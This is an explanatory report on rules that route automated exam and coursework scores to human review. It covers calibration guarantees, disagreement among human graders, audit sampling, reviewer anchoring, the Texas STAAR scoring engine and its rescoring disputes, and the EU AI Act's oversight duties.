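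The method applies to yes-or-no labels, so in grading it would fit a single rubric criterion better than a total score. A predictor estimates the probability that the work meets the criterion. With ε = 5%, the system answers no when the estimate is below 5%, answers yes when it is above 95%, and leaves everything in between to a person. The predictor must be calibrated overall, and its average prediction must be accurate within each group and within the parts of a group that the comparison rules pick out.

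Review rates can differ under this standard if one group's work is harder to judge. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) gives an example from software that predicts students' answers to mathematics questions. Using a single threshold, the software withheld 15% to 18% of predictions for school years 5 to 8, but 22% to 29% for years 9 to 11, probably because the older students had harder questions. Rates by gender were nearly equal, at 19% to 22%. Separate thresholds could equalise the rates by age, but might cause unnecessary reviews for younger students or more errors for older ones.

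The guarantee is weak for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the class and ε is 5%, all the permitted errors could fall in that group and affect half its answers. The permitted excess in reviews is also 5% of the whole class, so it too could equal half the group's answers. A department would need a much smaller ε, and therefore more reviews, to give such a group a useful guarantee. Casacuberta and Kanade concentrate on theory and tested their algorithms on synthetic data, so the number of extra reviews in real grading is unknown.

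### What the guarantees assume

The main assumption is that new answers resemble the calibration answers. A new question, a different scanner or an updated scoring model can violate this assumption, even if the software's confidence scores stay the same. Karim and colleagues mention changes in essay topics and candidates as risks to their own guarantee. Repeating the calibration for each exam restores the guarantee but takes some of the grading time that automation was meant to save.

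Exact counting also assumes that each checked score is an independent draw from the accepted scores. A sample of 59 answers from 12 students provides less evidence than 59 answers from 59 students, because one student's handwriting may cause several errors. A sample with no errors from questions 1 to 6 provides no evidence about question 7, because that question's rubric may omit a valid method.

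Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee applies to a population of answers, not to each individual answer. Kiyani and colleagues point out that no finite sample can provide a guarantee for every possible case without further assumptions. A student whose score was accepted under a 5% error limit may have written the kind of answer that the software nearly always scores incorrectly.

Finally, the human grades used for calibration have to be right. If 5% of them are wrong, even a perfect scoring system would pass the 59-score test only about 5% of the time.

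## Learning the rule when no grade is certainly right

The methods in the last two sections all need human grades that staff can treat as correct. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) train a deferral rule with fewer than 40% of the usual expert opinions, but they explicitly assume that the correct labels are already known. In grading, though, the label is itself an expert's opinion. On the 171 difficult answers at UC Irvine, two reviewers with the same rubric gave the same score only about 45% of the time.

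The results of learning to defer depend heavily on which grades are treated as correct. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, the system defers whenever the reviewer is more likely to be right than the software's best guess. Suppose a department has one human grade per answer and uses it as both the correct score and the reviewer's score. The reviewer is then always right by definition, so the trained system sends nearly everything to a person. If the department instead treats one UC Irvine reviewer's grades as correct and the other as the reviewer's, the reviewer is right about 45% of the time. On a typical answer, the system would then accept a score in which the software has only 50% confidence. Neither result is a good measure of how well the reviewers grade.

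Some methods can learn from imperfect labels. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) mentions one, LECOMH, which trains only on experts' noisy labels. But "noisy" suggests that a right label exists and that experts sometimes miss it, so the term fits a grader's misclick better than a disagreement between two graders about how much credit half a derivation deserves.

### Slips, unclear rubrics and differences of judgment

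For *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had 32 examiners re-mark papers from three exams. Pairs of examiners then discussed every item on which they disagreed, and Ofqual asked them why their marks differed. The reason they most often described as frequent was that they had read a phrase differently and disagreed about what the candidate meant. Nearly all of them also said that their marks differed at least sometimes because one examiner had overlooked something that deserved a mark. Other disagreements were about how to apply the mark scheme or when to give the benefit of the doubt.

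If a grader makes a slip, such as overlooking a line, a second look will usually correct it. The review is then worthwhile, and the corrected grade is a sound label for training a rule.

If the rubric is unclear, the instructor should clarify the wording once and rescore the whole class. Sending the answers to reviewers one at a time takes more work and may give equal work different scores. Staff should also remove from the training data any grades given under the old wording. Otherwise the rule will keep flagging answers for a problem that no longer exists.

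If two competent graders value the work differently, a review replaces one defensible score with another. Ofqual reports that over 80% of the mark changes made after candidates requested reviews in 2014 were no larger than the difference it accepts between equally skilled examiners. Some teachers called such requests a "one way bet" for candidates just below a grade boundary, because grades rarely went down. A trigger that flags only lost points creates a similar advantage, because it gives some students a second chance at a higher score while others with equally debatable scores don't get one.

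When there is no single right score, staff can still calculate the expected error from the range of grades that people give. Suppose a quarter of graders would give an answer 2 points, half would give it 3 and a quarter would give it 4. An automated score of 3 differs from a randomly chosen grader's score by 0.5 points on average. A reviewer's score would differ from another grader's by 0.75 points on average, so a review would increase the expected disagreement. An automated score of 1 differs by 2 points on average, so a review would reduce the expected disagreement by 1.25 points. The department needs several independent grades for a sample of answers, and it has to correct grading slips first so that they don't count as differences of opinion.

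### Choosing a reference grade

Most departments will want one reference grade per answer, or at least a clear test of whether a score is wrong. The table compares four ways to decide, using invented answers to a 4-point question. The adjudicated grade is the one graders agree on after re-examining the work. The acceptable range contains every score they could defend under the rubric.

| Automated score | Graders A, B, C | Grader A alone | Majority | Adjudicated grade | Acceptable range |
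|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 4: wrong | 3: right | 3: right | 3–4: right |
| 4 | 3, 3, 4 | 3: wrong | 3: wrong | 4: right | 4: right |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2: right | No majority | 3: wrong | 2–3: right |
| 4 | 4, 2, 2 | 4: right | 2: wrong | 2: wrong | 2: wrong |

The automatic scorer makes two errors whether its scores are compared with grader A's grades, the majority grades or the adjudicated grades, but each comparison gives a different pair of errors. On the second answer, graders A and B both overlooked a valid method, so the majority grade was wrong, and only a re-examination revealed this. A trigger that flagged this answer would look useful if judged against the majority grade but useless if judged against the adjudicated grade.

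Staff can also combine independent grades without resolving the disagreements. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1949 study in which Wiseman combined four examiners' scores on school entrance essays and didn't expect the examiners to agree. He claimed reliability of up to 0.946, though later researchers have questioned this.

The 2015 Ofqual study compared several of these approaches. It estimated each candidate's "true score" as the average of independent marks from examiners who had not seen the original marking. The original marks matched this score exactly for 18% of papers and were within two marks of it for 74%. When two examiners marked a paper independently and then agreed on a mark, these figures rose to 28% and 86%. This method did best, but only by 5 to 6 percentage points over having one examiner review the original marking. The comparison slightly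 favours it because the average included the marks each pair started from. Using the average as the true score also assumes that the middle opinion is right.

Ofqual also tested a range of acceptable marks, ignoring any change of up to two or three marks. This moved the results away from the estimated true score, and the wider range did worse. Some small differences were therefore real errors, and a deferral rule trained with a wide range would learn to accept them.

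### When the human grade is the mistake

AlGhamdi used adjudication in his study of Claude Code. He graded 20 exams before looking at the automated scores, then found that his grades differed from the software's by at least half a mark on 116 of 440 items. He settled 19 of these by going back to the marking scheme. He raised eight of his own grades to match the software's and changed three more for reasons unrelated to its scores. He overrode the software seven times and once confirmed his own grade against a score that was too high.

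If he had counted every disagreement as a software error, at least eight of those errors would have been his own. The other 97 disagreements remained unresolved because the re-examination hadn't shown either grade to be wrong. A rule trained to predict disagreement with his original grades would have learned mostly from these cases.

The agreement figures overstate the software's accuracy because they come from the grades after these changes, which included correcting seven of the software's own mistakes. On 15 other exams where AlGhamdi changed nothing, the first automated run was too high by 1.18 marks on average, compared with 0.68 on the adjudicated exams, and the average absolute difference was 1.45 marks, compared with 0.85. With so few exams, chance could explain some of this gap. AlGhamdi also had no second grader and re-examined only items on which the scores differed, so any mistakes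 he shared with the software would have remained.

### How biased labels favour the wrong rule

Wrong labels do the most damage when the errors are in one direction. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) showed this in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, using factual questions instead of student work. Two language models answered the questions and stated their confidence. The researchers then chose between the raw confidence and several adjusted versions, using labels from software that checked whether each answer exactly matched a reference answer.

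The versions were compared by Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and a label of 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, so lower is better. On 141 test answers, the chosen versions looked 0.239 better than raw confidence, but with labels from people they were 0.103 worse.

The exact-match check rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Each wrongly rejected answer makes a cautious rule, one that assigns lower confidence, look better. For one correct answer, the raw confidence was 1.00 and an adjusted version was 0.72. If the answer is labeled correct, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the raw confidence scores better. If it is mislabeled as incorrect, the errors are 1 and 0.52, so the adjusted version scores better. The wrong label shifts the difference between the squared errors by 0.56, twice the gap between the two confidences. If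 two rules give an answer the same confidence, a wrong label on it doesn't affect the choice between them.

With an 80% confidence threshold, the badly chosen versions accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the disadvantage shrank to 0.017, which could be due to chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same calculation applies to grading. If human graders overlook valid methods, their grades will make good automated scores look wrong, and a rule learned from those grades will tend to send too much work to review. The rule will tend to send too little if graders are inclined to approve whatever score the software gave. A department therefore needs to know how often its reference grades are wrong and in which direction.

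### Errors that nobody checks

If people check only flagged answers, errors among the accepted scores stay hidden. A rule trained on those checks has no examples of the missed errors, so it may keep missing them. Saketos and colleagues face the same problem in their work on review queues, where the system receives the expert's answer only for the cases it defers, and only once the expert reaches them.

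An audit sample fills the gap. Suppose software scores 10,000 answers and the triggers flag 2,000, of which reviewers find 600 wrong. Staff then draw 200 of the 8,000 accepted answers at random, and graders find 10 wrong scores. Since each audited answer had a 1 in 40 chance of selection, it stands for 40 answers:

| | Answers | Graded | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
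| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Accepted | 8,000 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,200 | 610 | | 1,000 |

The triggers therefore caught about 600 of 1,000 errors, or 60%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 10 errors in 200 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0% for the error rate. At those rates, the triggers missed between about 190 and 720 errors and caught between 45% and 76% of the total. An audit of 800 answers that found 40 errors would narrow that range to about 53% to 68%.

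Weighting each answer by one divided by its chance of selection also matters when staff train a rule. Of the 2,200 graded answers, 610 are wrong, so a regression without weights would start from an error rate of 28% when the true rate is about 10%. DeSalvo and colleagues use the same weighting to train deferral rules and note that it gives the right loss on average. Feng and colleagues used it to test their own automated grader. They labelled all 167 answers on which it disagreed with other graders, plus 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831, so each of the 233 counted as about 3.6 answers.

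An audit can include more of the doubtful scores as long as staff record each answer's chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the accepted scores look doubtful and contain 200 errors, while the other 7,000 also contain 200. Drawing 100 from each group would find about 23 errors, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 200 from all 8,000, and so provide more examples for learning the rule. But each error found in the larger group would count as 70 in the estimate of total errors, so that estimate would be no more precise than one from the random sample. Every accepted answer also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a type of answer that the audit never includes.

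The 10 errors in the audit are disagreements between the software and a human grader. If a second look showed that four were the grader's mistakes, the estimate of missed errors would fall from 400 to 240, and the share of errors caught would rise to 71%. For a fair comparison, staff would also have to re-examine the 600 flagged errors, or at least a random sample of them. They should also re-examine some answers on which the grader and the software agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

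### Confidence that ignores the page

In systems that transcribe handwriting first, the model scores the transcript and never sees the page. Its confidence then leaves out the chance that the transcript is wrong. The full chance of a wrong score is

P(wrong) = P(read correctly) × P(wrong if read correctly) + P(misread) × P(wrong if misread)

Suppose software misreads 12% of the pages, close to the share of problematic transcripts at UC Irvine. Suppose also that 2% of scores are wrong when the transcript is right and 50% when it isn't. The overall error rate is then 0.88 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.50, or 7.8%, even though the model's confidence on a typical transcript may be 98%.

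If misreadings are equally common at every level of confidence, they alone make 6% of accepted scores wrong, so no confidence threshold can keep the error rate within a 5% limit. Recalibrating against human grades of the original pages would lower the average confidence to about 92%, but it couldn't identify the misread pages.

A transcript that makes mathematical sense is weak evidence that the model read the work correctly, because models use context to interpret what is on the page. Yu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4.1-mini added missing parentheses around 2/3. It also read 1 − 2/3 where the minus sign was so faint that the expression could have been the mixed number 1⅔. Both guesses were right and protected the student from an unfair deduction. The same reliance on context can produce plausible mathematics that the student never wrote.

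The software may also transcribe crossed-out lines or drop valid symbols next to them. When the team told it to ignore crossed-out work, it often removed valid content too.

A deferral rule needs evidence from the image, such as crossed-out lines, tightly written fractions or differences between two separate readings. Auditors should grade from the scan and record whether a misreading caused any scoring error. Without that record, the rule might end up flagging a particular rubric item as unreliable when the real problem was the handwriting.

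### Do reviewers drift towards the score they see?

Reviewers tend to agree more with a previous mark when they can see it. *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979) reports an experiment in which two senior examiners re-marked 200 papers, half of them with the original marks and comments removed. According to Ofqual's 2015 report, new and old marks differed by 2.74 on average when the originals were visible and by 5.51 when they weren't.

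Closer agreement does not prove that the new marks were worse. In Ofqual's study, examiners who could see the original marking came closer to the estimated true score than examiners who re-marked alone without it, perhaps because the earlier comments drew their attention to points they would otherwise have missed.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the drift more directly by using deliberately wrong scores. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise scored 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct. From the list, the teachers could work out that the fair score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The experiment randomly attributed the wrong score to a colleague or to an AI system.

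When the 5 was too low, the teachers' own scores were an average of 1.39 points from the fair score if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. The difference estimated by a regression was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference.

The teachers thus left about half of a 3-point underscoring error in place, even though the list had already marked the work for them. Every group saw a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error was due to seeing it. The result matters for the triggers at UC Irvine because they mostly send reviewers scores that may be too low, and teachers in this experiment corrected that kind of error less fully when they thought it came from AI.

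Experts sometimes give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found with radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*, France (2026) reports that teaching assistants at the University of Michigan agreed with 88% of an AI tool's rubric judgments on essays. The tool may have been right that often, or the assistants may have deferred to it. Having them grade some of the essays without seeing its judgments would help distinguish these explanations.

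Using a language model as the second reader doesn't remove the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gave model judges a random earlier score as if it were genuine, and concludes that such scores compromise the judges' independence. The prompt for a second model should therefore leave out the first score.

### What blind review costs

Blind review, in which the reviewer grades without seeing the automated score, takes longer because the reviewer has to grade the whole answer. It also hides the reason for the flag, which could show the reviewer where to look. Adding a second blind grader takes even more time. In the Ofqual study, after both examiners in a pair had marked ten papers, they needed between half an hour and more than an hour to resolve their differences. Vidal Rodeiro, in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking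 models*, notes that exam boards struggle to recruit enough examiners to mark papers even once.

A department could save time by limiting blind grading to samples. Suppose a blind grade takes three minutes and a review with the score visible takes one. Grading all 2,000 flagged answers and the 200 audited ones blind would take 110 hours. Blind grading only the 200 audited answers and a random 200 of the flagged ones would take 20 hours, and reviewing the other 1,800 with the score visible would take 30.

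The blind sample of flagged answers would show whether ordinary reviewers find fewer errors than they should. Graders could still see the automated score after recording their own, as AlGhamdi did, and correct mistakes in either score.

### The planned UC Irvine data

Researchers could use the noisy part of UC Irvine's planned data release, which has uncorrected transcripts, to test whether a rule detects likely misreadings. Yu and colleagues also assigned reviewers to class sections instead of to flagged answers. If the release includes all of those reviews, it will contain errors that the triggers missed.

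However, the reviewers' labels may lean towards the automated scores, as noted earlier. Yu and colleagues describe comparing two reviewers only for the 171 difficult answers. When an answer has a single verdict, researchers would find it hard to tell a reviewer's mistake from a difference of judgment. The evaluation also left out pages that the software could not process, which are among those that most need human review.

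The paper came out in March 2026, but neither the noisy data nor the version with corrected transcripts appears to have been released by early December. Its authors knew of no other public set of calculus solutions with expert grades.

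## Running a review rule in public examinations

Most of the review rules described so far have run only in experiments. Since December 2023, Texas has applied one to millions of public examination answers a year. Its tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), count towards school ratings, and a student who fails may have to take a remedial class. Each reading test, from grade 3 to the second year of high-school English, includes two short written answers and an essay.

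An automated engine first scores every answer written in English, while people score all the Spanish tests. The engine, which is not a large language model, combines measures of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety, with measures of meaning. Its developers fit separate models for each question using answers that people have already scored.

### Which answers go to people

Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) promises that at least 25% of answers will go to trained human scorers, whose score then replaces the engine's. The details are in Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report from Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the engine. An answer could reach a person for one of three reasons:

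| Reason | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Condition code | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| All | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The confidence value comes from a regression that predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score, much like the one Li and colleagues trained on short science answers. Answers with confidence values in the lowest tenth go to a person. A few days after testing ended, Cambium retrained the engine on that spring's human scores and rescored every answer. The share in the table is larger than a tenth because an answer went to a person if either version of the engine put it in the lowest tenth.

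The human scorers don't see the engine's score. One person scores each short answer, and a second scores a quarter of them as a check. Two people score every essay, and an expert steps in if their scores differ by more than one point on either part of the rubric.

A condition code labels an unusual response, such as one that is very short or mostly copied. In spring 2024, only three of the nine codes sent an answer to a person, although the 2023 description suggests that coded answers go to people. The other six gave an automatic zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, repeated text, answers that were too short (eight words or fewer for an essay) and essays copied from the test (80% matching the passage, the question or the directions).

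About 10% of essays, or some 320,000, received an automatic zero for one of these reasons. In grade 3 it was nearly 16%. The random sample appears to have excluded these essays, because it contained 9.0% of all essays, a tenth of the remaining 90%, and the figures for individual grades fit the same pattern. Blank pages hardly need human review, but an essay that is 80% quotation may still contain a few sentences of the student's own. The technical report has no human scores to show how often such essays deserved points. Having people score even a small sample of the automatic zeros would help answer this.

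### Finding errors and counting them

Low-confidence routing selects scores that are likely to be wrong so that a person can replace them. The random sample is an audit sample that shows how often the engine and people disagree on ordinary answers as well as difficult ones. Texas also needs the random sample to retrain the engine, because difficult answers alone don't represent students' answers as a whole.

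The technical report doesn't give the number of disagreements that remain among the accepted scores, but its counts for the two samples are detailed enough to estimate it. About 2.85 million two-point short answers were outside the random sample, excluding those with condition codes. The engine and the final human score differed on 21.3% of the random sample, so one would expect about 607,000 differences among the 2.85 million. Low-confidence routing sent 566,000 of these answers to people, and the scores differed on about 223,000 of them, which is 37% of the expected total. That leaves about 384,000 differences among the 2.28 million accepted scores, or 17%.

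The same calculation gives these results for the other questions. For essays, the table counts only differences of at least two points on the six-point score for ideas.

| Question | Differed in random sample | Differed when confidence was low | Share of differences found | Differed among accepted scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short answer, 1 point | 4.3% | 15.2% | 62% | 2.0% |
| Short answer, 2 points | 21.3% | 39.4% | 37% | 17% |
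| Essay, ideas | 9.7% | 17.4% | 37% | 7.7% |

Confidence works best on the one-point questions, where students rewrite a sentence and there is little room for judgment. On the two-point questions, which cover a reading passage and allow partial credit, most of the scoring differences go unreviewed.

A difference between the engine's score and the human score is not necessarily an engine error. In the random sample, two human scorers differed on an average of 6% of the one-point answers and 24% of the two-point answers, slightly more often than the engine differed from the final human score. This comparison favours the engine a little, because experts had settled some of the human disagreements before the final score. Cambium had also trained the engine on about 29% of the sampled short answers and 17% of the sampled essays. Still, the engine seems to match people on ordinary answers about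 as well as they match each other.

The engine does worse on low-confidence answers. For the two-point questions, it agreed with the final human score on an average of 60% of these answers, while two people agreed on 69%. Sending these answers to people is therefore reasonable, although a single human score is also far from certain.

Reviewing the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence fixes the amount of reviewing in advance, whether or not a question needs it. On a one-point question in grade 9, people read 75,321 low-confidence answers and agreed with the engine on 95.1% of them. Two people agreed with each other on 94.6%, so those reviews probably improved little. On a two-point question in grade 10, the engine agreed with people on only 59.6% of the low-confidence answers, while two people agreed on 76.6%. Moving reviews from the first question to the second would have corrected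 more scores for the same effort. A rule based on the expected gain from each review would do this automatically.

### What the condition codes found

The three codes that sent answers to people performed very differently. About 65,000 answers had the code for unfamiliar vocabulary, which means that few of their words appeared in the engine's training answers. On every question, expert scorers gave zero to between 97% and 100% of these answers. Cambium suggests that they may no longer need a human reader. Scoring them zero automatically would save tens of thousands of expert readings, but it would add to the zeros that nobody audits. A few of the added zeros would be wrong. On one grade 3 question, for example, about 1% of 12,618 such answers earned a point.

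The code for unusual scores covers about 30,000 essays. An essay gets this code if the engine's two models differ by more than one point, or if it is very short but scores above the minimum. The first condition resembles the check for disagreement between repeated runs, and the second is a consistency check that needs no answer key. Human scores for these essays ranged from zero to full marks. In grade 3, 92% of the essays earned at least one point for ideas, while in grade 6 nearly half earned none. This wide range supports sending them to people, but the technical report doesn't compare the human scores with the engine's, so it is unclear how many scores the reviews changed.

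The third code is for answers that resemble ones people had marked as unscorable. It was hardly used because there were too few examples to train on. In grade 4, it flagged 532 essays, and people gave 51% of them points for ideas. Automatically giving those students a zero would have been a serious mistake.

Cambium also compared agreement across groups of students. Every question met the agency's criteria for girls and for Black, Latino and white students. One two-point question narrowly failed for boys and for students learning English. This comparison covers all sampled answers, so it doesn't show whether the accepted scores are equally reliable for each group.

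These figures are all from spring 2024. In July 2026, the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page listed no later edition of the study, so there is no comparable evidence on the tests that prompted the largest wave of complaints.

### Why rescoring requests don't measure the error rate

Texas districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, the reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had given 58% of those scores and people the other 42%.

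About 21% of the 2026 requests therefore led to a higher score. This is not the error rate for all answers, because districts choose which ones to submit. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that districts pay $50 per request, but only if the score stays the same. This gives districts a reason to submit answers that look underscored, and it favours districts with money to risk. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and at $50 each the 65% that didn't improve would have cost it about $176,000.

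The agency also does not let a requested rescore lower a score, so disagreement between two readers can only help the student. In the 2024 random sample, the human score for an essay's ideas differed from the engine's by at least one point on 46% of essays. The average scores were almost the same, so the human score was probably higher on about 23%. If Texas had rescored essays at random and kept only the increases, more than a fifth of the scores would have gone up even though the engine was not too strict on average. A success rate of 21% is therefore compatible with ordinary disagreement.

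The agency prefers to report changed scores as a share of all open-ended answers. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests, and fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended answers changed score. This figure understates the possible errors just as badly, because it counts every answer that nobody rescored as correctly scored.

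The split between people and the engine is also hard to interpret. People gave the original score for 42% of the answers whose scores were raised, but they scored only about 28% of all answers in 2024. If that share was similar in 2026 and districts were equally likely to challenge scores from people and from the engine, scores from people went up nearly twice as often. However, people receive the difficult answers, on which any two readers are more likely to disagree. A fair comparison would require the number of requests for each type of score and the difficulty of the answers.

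### The districts' case and the agency's reply

Some score changes are hard to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted that year improved. Even if Dallas chose its cases very well, increases of that size suggest something went wrong with a group of essays. Automatic zeros are one possible cause, since they were most common in grade 3 the year before, but no published analysis confirms this.

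Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, told the newspaper that two years of such results were "a pattern" and that they had damaged trust in the system. She wanted changes to the engine rather than an end to automated scoring. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, had 79 tests rescored, and about 37% received higher scores. She complained mainly that the state's school ratings make no allowance for error in the scores.

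The consequences for individual students can be large. At one Dallas high school, 22 of the 59 tests submitted for review received higher scores, and seven students went from failing to passing. The principal doubted that many families there would have risked $50 of their own money.

The agency replied to Rinehart that rescoring had changed both human and automated scores, and that the differences reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". It also pointed out that districts usually submit the tests most likely to change. A spokesperson told Menchaca that scoring all essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

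A group of districts had already challenged automated scoring in court and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. That is a fair description of a single rescore, but many rescores together could show more. If several people independently gave the same third-grade essays much higher scores than the engine had, the engine would more likely be the one in error.

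### One point below the next level

In 2025, Texas added a second route to human review. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* requires the Texas Education Agency to rescore a student's writing, without a request and at no cost to the district, if one more point on it would lift the student to the next overall performance level. According to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the requirement takes effect in the 2027–28 school year, but the agency chose to start with the December 2025 tests, with a person doing the rescoring.

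The rule selects work for review based on the consequence of an error, regardless of how doubtful the score is. Two students may both be one point short of a boundary, one with an essay on which two human scorers agreed and the other with an essay that only the engine has scored. The rule sends both essays to a person, although the second student is more likely to gain from the review. Low-confidence routing does not depend on how close the student is to a boundary. Texas applies the two criteria separately, whereas an expected-harm rule would combine them.

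The new rule does catch the case where a small underscoring error costs a student a level, even if the engine's confidence was high. Families and schools also no longer have to notice the problem or risk a fee. But several other errors remain outside its reach:

- A student two points short gets no automatic rescore, even if the essay deserved four more points.
- A student just above the boundary keeps the higher level even if the essay was overscored.
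- An error in one of the short reading answers doesn't lead to a rescore of that answer.

Because the rule covers only students below the boundary, it will also move up some students whose original score was reasonable. Suppose 1,000 students are one point short and a second reader would raise 23% of their essays and lower another 23%, as in the rough estimate above. Then 230 students reach the next level. Those whose essays are lowered usually stay in the same level, and nobody rereads the essays of students just above the boundary. The rule thus makes the boundary slightly easier to reach, which isn't the same as making the scores more accurate. Legislators may well want this, since failing a student unfairly can do more harm than passing one by mistake.

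The automatic rescores could produce better evidence than the requests do, because a student's total decides which essays are rescored and districts don't pick the ones that look underscored. Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts in January that they would receive a report with the original and updated essay scores, and the agency's *STAAR Grades 3–8 2026 Test Administration Reporting Student Data File Format* adds a field for automatic rescores. If the state published all the score pairs, including any in which the second reader gave fewer points, researchers could see how often and in which direction scores change. The results would still apply only to students near a boundary.

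### Errors that routing did not find

In September 2026, about 27,200 Texas students received additional credit on their reading tests. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, explains that the questions asked for a number, a word or a short phrase, and that the automated scoring engine had scored none of the corrected answers. Content experts found the problem in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams. Scores rose on 1.7% of them, which improved the ratings of nine schools and five districts. Because the review did not depend on requests, the 1.7% is a better indication of how common the problem was than the success rate of rescoring requests.

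According to news reports from 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared her students' state test essays with their preliminary scores and noticed that some of the scores made no sense. The state then found that automated scoring had given wrong scores to about 1,400 essays.

A fault of that size is easy to miss in a random sample. If a state scored 500,000 essays, 1,400 wrong scores would lower overall agreement by less than 0.3 percentage points, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. A rule that sends low-confidence scores to review would also miss them if the fault arose after the engine had calculated its confidence. Giving teachers both the essays and the scores early enough for corrections adds a check that doesn't depend on the scoring system.

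### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which includes most software that scores examinations. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

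The Act doesn't require a person to check every score, and it sets no minimum share such as the 25% in Texas. An exam board would still have to decide which answers to review and show that its reviewers can realistically find and correct errors. A reviewer who sees the automatic scores and approves hundreds an hour may have the authority to override them but too little time to notice which are wrong.

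The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The original date applies to exam boards unless the postponement became law before then.
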